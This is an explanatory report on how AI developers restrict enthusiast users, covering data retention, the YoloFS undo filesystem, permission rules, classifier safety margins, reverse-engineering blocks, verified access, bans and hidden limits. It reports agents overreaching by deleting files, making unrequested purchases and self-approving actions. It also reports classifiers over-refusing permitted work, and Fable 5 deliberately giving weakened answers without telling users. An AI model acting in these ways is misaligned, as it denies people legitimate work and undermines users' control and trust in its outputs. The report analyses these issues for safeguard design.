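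Opting out can also be harder than it looks. Stanford HAI reports that six leading US companies use customers' conversations to improve their models and that some offer no way to opt out. On at least two of the services Christakis compared, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the user's opt-out for the whole conversation. Enthusiasts who like to give feedback may often override their opt-out without knowing it.

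Developers reply that they need to keep data to catch serious misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that an attacker can spread a task over many sessions and accounts, so checking each request and then discarding it would miss the pattern. This is a good argument for keeping data for a limited time and searching it automatically, but developers need separate consent to show people's conversations to contractors to improve a chatbot's style.

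Business customers have won more control. Many banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations found the 30-day rule hard to accept, so Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, due to roll out in stages from autumn 2026. It will let customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems will still search the data for signs of misuse or stolen passwords, but they will send any flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee will have to read the conversations. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models without Anthropic keeping their data. OpenAI introduced a similar policy the month before Anthropic's announcement, according to The Stack.

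Anthropic designed this arrangement for organisations, so it does little for a hobbyist with a personal subscription. It also changes who monitors enthusiasts in the workplace. If an employee's experiment with an agent is flagged, a colleague may read the session.

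## Which restrictions reduce harm without driving enthusiasts away?

A developer that finds customers using its product dangerously can make their mistakes easier to reverse, block some of their requests, or restrict their accounts. Any of these can cause *displacement*, in which users move to products or models with fewer safeguards. A restriction that seems to prevent a lot of harm can still be a bad idea if it burdens too many harmless users or drives too many people away.

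### Letting users undo an agent's changes

Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of misused files, also built YoloFS to make such accidents reversible. YoloFS is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, and it sits between a coding agent and the user's real files. When the agent edits, renames or deletes something, YoloFS records the change separately and shows the agent the altered version. The agent can't accept changes itself, so the real files stay as they were until the user reviews and accepts the changes.

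YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files that changed. If the list looks wrong, the agent can go back to the previous snapshot and try something else.

Undoing a change doesn't help if the agent has read a password and sent it to someone. YoloFS therefore pauses the agent before it opens sensitive files and asks the user. The prompt names the file, which is much easier to judge than a long command. The user can turn the answer into a lasting rule for that file or folder, and the rule applies whatever command the agent uses to access it.

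The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 routine tasks, such as formatting code, in which the command also did hidden damage, such as deleting source files. Claude Code with YoloFS detected and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it treated the changes as normal, but the user could still have rejected them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks.

On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a single file, Claude Code succeeded about equally often with YoloFS (99%) and without it (98%). Users had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4, because it runs commands in a sandbox and asks the user only when a command has to run outside it. However, in the tasks with hidden damage, Codex asked to leave the sandbox without showing what the command would do.

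These tests were small and artificial. The projects with hidden damage had no more than 41 lines of code, and a script simulated the user. Real people might accept a long list of changes at the end as carelessly as they approve individual prompts. YoloFS also protects only files on the user's computer, so it would not have saved Grigorev's database or Yue's emails, which were on other companies' servers. Those companies would have to offer their own protection, for example by waiting a week before erasing anything an agent deletes.

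Even so, this is probably the most promising kind of restriction against accidents. It lets enthusiasts leave an agent running all night, as many want to, so they have little reason to disable the restriction or switch to another product.

### Rules that users write in advance

Developers can also reduce interruptions by letting users set rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had asked for.

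One group of participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and left the other ten, including all those that overreached, for participants to decide. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

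| | Approved each action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. The difference from the first group was statistically significant, but the difference from the second was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had recruited extra people for the rules group only, but the pattern was the same without them.

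The rules failed mainly because they left most decisions open. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The first group approved only 40%. Selection could explain part of that gap, because people who chose "never" for private information didn't get prompts about it, so more permissive people answered them. But selection can't explain why the group with rules blocked less overreach in total, and Yan's data don't show the cause.

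Every request to read private information that day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all those requests without interfering with any task. Only 10 of the 35 people chose that rule.

Yan warns that the results may not apply to experienced users or to decisions with real consequences. Experienced users of coding agents seem to make the opposite mistake. Many of the rules Anthropic found among Claude Code users approved almost any action in advance. Experts also tend to write rules about commands, and such rules are easy to get around by accident. In 52 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, a filter failed because it checked a command's wording and not its effect on the files.

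Experts have the advantage of usually knowing what they must not lose. If a programmer writes the rule "never delete the live database" and software enforces it, the rule still applies when the programmer is tired. A developer could suggest a few such rules during setup and warn people that the "ask" option protects them only if they read the question.

### The settings that companies offer

Commercial agents often give users a poor choice of settings. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that the companies tended to offer either frequent permission prompts or automated decisions that users could barely see or control. Automated review of an agent's actions can spare users many prompts, but it makes mistakes, so users need to know when it is on.

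Users did not always know what they had allowed an AI product to do. Anthropic's Claude chatbot sometimes approved actions itself, such as creating an email draft, even under a setting called "Needs approval". In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could not withdraw an agent's access to a folder after granting it, and an old session still had that access when they reopened it. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve any in advance, while its agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser it controlled. Codex had a clear switch for automated review, but it applied to every tool in the session.

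These products change quickly, so some of the faults may have been fixed. They still help explain why an enthusiast would turn off all the checks, since someone who can't relax the prompts for harmless actions must either tolerate them all or remove them all. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academics. None combined low user effort with precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement, and only six clearly let users change their decisions later.

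### The safety margin

Undo functions and permission settings only help people who want to avoid harm, so developers also use safety classifiers to block dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the *safety margin*. Requiring requests to look clearly safe catches dangerous ones that look only slightly suspicious. The margin also means that someone who partly evades the classifier may get help only with harmless requests.

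Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model. In cybersecurity, the company sorts requests into four categories. The classifiers should always block requests for the worst tools, such as ransomware. Until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate, the classifiers also block penetration testing and code that exploits a flaw, which security professionals need every day. Lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, often gets through, but much of it falls within the margin. Ordinary debugging should get through, and any block there is a mistake.

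A classifier that is right 99% of the time can still block mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that the classifier blocks 99% of these and 1% of the rest. It then blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

If a wider margin caught the last harmful request too, but blocked 5% of the harmless ones, the number of harmless requests blocked would rise by almost 40,000, to 49,995. If each extra block delayed a user by a minute, catching that last request would take up about 670 hours of other people's time. That would be worthwhile if the request would have helped someone shut down a hospital, but not if the attacker could have got the same answer from a free model.

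Restrictions also burden some users more than others. In Anthropic's early data, Fable 5's classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but as Tech Jack Solutions points out, that average is a poor guide for people whose work tends to trigger them. Enthusiasts are likely to trigger them often, because taking things apart and testing their limits can look like preparing an attack.

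Anthropic limits the disruption to users by passing most blocked requests to a weaker model, so they usually still get an answer. It can also narrow a restriction after release. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which cut these interruptions by about 85% in its tests. Professional research in areas such as virology stayed blocked.

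So most of the biology blocks were avoidable, but Anthropic took about two months to stop them. The company argues that without a wide margin at launch, it would have had to delay the model for everyone. That is a reasonable defence as long as the company later narrows the margin. But the 85% figure measures only the benefit to users. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but gives no comparable figure for how many the classifier missed before and after the change.

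### Reverse Engineer Anything

In October 2026, hobbyists discovered that coding agents were good at reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions without its original code or designs. A free tool called Reverse Engineer Anything, which connects to Claude Code or Codex, had more than 342,000 stars on GitHub within days of going viral. *'Reverse-Engineer Anything' Is the New Wild West of AI* (Koebler, 2026) describes people using AI to remove adverts from smart TVs and baby monitors, and to revive exercise mirrors that had stopped working because the manufacturer abandoned them. One person gave Claude Code the model number of their parents' TV, and it found the TV on the wifi, removed 25 of the manufacturer's software packages and wrote a new home screen.

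Other uses were less innocent. Someone who said they made guitar pedals claimed to have copied three competitors' products in 72 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports that scammers were threatening to turn game developers' demos into complete games and release them first.

Within weeks, many hobbyists could no longer do this work. By the end of October, users reported that Claude was refusing to reverse engineer anything, and some game developers said it would not work on their own projects. Tom's Hardware links the refusals on games to a new instruction, which users claimed to have found, telling the model not to recreate specific existing games. According to Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, a developer who had used OpenAI's Codex on Samsung TVs lost their account for "cyber abuse", and others received warnings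 or restrictions.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had officially banned reverse engineering. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* that Anthropic's classifiers react to the analysis of compiled software because attackers use such analysis to look for flaws. When the classifiers flag a request to one of the newest models, Claude Code sends it to the older Opus 4.8 and stays on that model until the user switches back. Anthropic's documentation says this does not count against the account. On 26 October, OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni wrote on X that his company's blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", and that they were being fixed.

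He was probably right that the boundary is hard to draw. Anthropic's policy doesn't forbid people to study the security of systems they own, but a request to take apart a TV's software looks the same whoever owns the TV. Even proof of ownership wouldn't rule out misuse, because a flaw someone finds in their own TV usually exists in every other TV of that model.

The two companies made similar mistakes, but the consequences for their customers were very different. A hobbyist whose request went to Opus 4.8 had a less capable assistant for the evening, while one who lost an OpenAI account could no longer use it for anything. It is unclear how much harm either company prevented. The classifiers may have stopped some real attackers, but they were poorly suited to dealing with cloned games, which are mainly a copyright issue.

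### How many people leave?

Some users told Koebler that they were moving to open-weight models in response. Matt Brown, a security consultant, said he was buying hardware to run them because companies' guardrails changed "randomly" and without warning. He didn't want to build his work around a product that would eventually lock him out. He had already used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.

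These accounts show that displacement happens, but not how common it is. Brown is a professional with the skill and money to run his own models, and Koebler expects that having to do so will keep most people from this kind of tinkering. We also don't know what share of researchers chose Meta's open-weight models to avoid risking an account, or what share of Reddit's jailbreakers regrouped on Discord. Probably few people leave, but they may include many of the most capable users.

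Whether displacement cancels out the benefit of a restriction depends on how many users leave and how much riskier they become. Suppose 10,000 people use an agent and each has a 1% chance of causing serious harm with it in a year, which makes about 100 incidents. A restriction cuts that chance to 0.5% for users who stay, but it rises to 2% for those who leave for a product with fewer safeguards.

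| Share of users who leave | Incidents among those who stay | Incidents among those who leave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10% | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| One third | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| Half | 25 | 100 | 125 |

In this example, the restriction does more harm than good only if more than a third of users leave. That threshold would be lower if the restriction had less effect on the users who stayed, and higher if those who left moved to a less capable product, which would be less dangerous if misused.

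Blocking a task achieves least when another model can do it just as well. Anthropic says the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could do so for the tasks in Amazon's report on Fable 5. Blocking such tasks would hardly slow down an attacker willing to switch models, but defenders and hobbyists would lose time. The developer would also no longer see what the users who left were doing or hear about the faults they found.

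A developer could estimate how many people its classifiers drive away. If a classifier scores each request and blocks those above a threshold, people whose requests scored just above the threshold should be very similar to those whose requests scored just below. The developer could compare how many in each group cancelled or cut back over the next few months. It couldn't see where they went, but it could ask a sample of them.

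### Verified access

One way to keep skilled users is to check who they are and then block them less. OpenAI announced such a programme for cybersecurity in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026), and conceded that restrictions had "created friction for good-faith work". Anthropic has a similar programme. Cornelißen reports that it is open to individuals, including independent researchers and open-source maintainers, though approval is not guaranteed.

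OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals over 18 can apply for Daybreak Blue, which makes some models refuse less often when the user is doing authorised defensive work. Only approved organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI says some individuals may get it as an exception. As of late November 2026, the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, refused less often only for users with Red. An independent enthusiast could therefore pass every check and still face the standard safeguards on the newest models, which are the ones early adopters most want to try.

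The programmes also don't suit many hobbyists. Someone who wants to remove adverts from a TV isn't doing defensive security work, and might reasonably feel they shouldn't have to apply. People who post under a pseudonym, as Pliny does, may not want to give a company their real name.

Verification is a limited safeguard because confirming someone's identity doesn't show how they will use the model. One of the undergraduates in Anthropic's report on misuse had interned at a security company, which might have looked good on an application. A criminal could also steal a verified account. But people who have proved their identity have more to lose by misusing the model, and investigators can find them more easily.

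For professionals, verified access is probably better than a wide safety margin alone, because it lets a company keep strict filters for unverified users without driving away the people who most need the blocked features. To help enthusiasts as well, companies would need to offer a quick, cheap verification tier for people working on their own devices, with access to recent models.

### Warnings and bans

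Companies can also respond to suspicious activity in stages. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI introduced additional automated checks on requests about cybersecurity and biology. The user sees a notice that the answer may take longer. If a user makes many requests that look risky, the checks can temporarily apply to all requests from that account, whatever the subject. These broader checks stop when the account's recent activity no longer meets the criteria, but more such requests can extend them.

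OpenAI tells users that the notice doesn't in itself mean they have broken a rule. They can wait for the check to finish or retry with a faster, less capable model. For most people, a false alarm therefore means some delay and annoyance, so the check is a proportionate response to weak evidence. However, a security engineer may face delays for as long as they do their normal job, and clicking the thumbs-down button doesn't remove the checks.

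A warning also gives deliberate attackers a chance to change their approach. Tesla drivers learned to satisfy a sensor without watching the road, and some AI users will learn to word their requests more innocently. Someone planning an attack will probably open another account. Warnings are therefore best suited to people who did not realise they were doing something risky.

A ban stops a known account immediately and is clearly right for the criminal and state-linked groups that Anthropic and OpenAI have caught. A ban based only on a classifier is much harder to justify. In the example of a million requests, if each request came from a different person and the company banned everyone it blocked, it would ban about 101 harmless people for every harmful one.

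Bans are also likely to cause the most displacement, since a banned user can only go elsewhere or come back under another name. After the bans for reverse engineering, even people with working accounts had a reason to keep an alternative ready. Before banning anyone for ambiguous behaviour, a company should have a person review the evidence. It should also explain which rule the user broke and offer a real appeal. In the meantime, it could restrict only the feature in question, so that a mistake about a TV doesn't cut someone off from their other work.

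### Hidden limits

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it also limited the model in a way that users could not see. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic disclosed this, but only in one paragraph of a 319-page document. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

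The case for keeping restrictions secret is that people who see a refusal can reword their request until it gets through. If they get a plausible but mediocre answer instead, they may never realise they were blocked. Anthropic said its approach avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Researchers and developers objected within hours, including some who usually support Anthropic's safety work. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it appalling to lose, in an underhand way, access to the best models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the restriction "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use the model for the same research.

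By the next day, Anthropic had apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. It warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the limits.

The critics were right to object to the secrecy, whatever one thinks of the limit itself. A harmless user who gets a visible refusal can rephrase the question, complain or try another product, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it, and the developer never hears about the false positive. Even if only 300 requests in a million get a worse answer, anyone doing AI research has to wonder about every disappointing reply, because nobody can tell which ones were affected.

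Enthusiasts are also especially likely to find a hidden limit, because they compare models, read long technical documents and publish what they notice. In this case, the limit stayed secret for about a day. A company that hides a limit will probably gain little protection from determined users, and will lose the trust of the people it depends on to report faults.

Both companies now describe more open ways of switching models. Anthropic says its Fable models are meant to make it visible when they hand a request to a weaker model, although some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no answer. OpenAI says its option to retry with a faster model will never switch models without notice.
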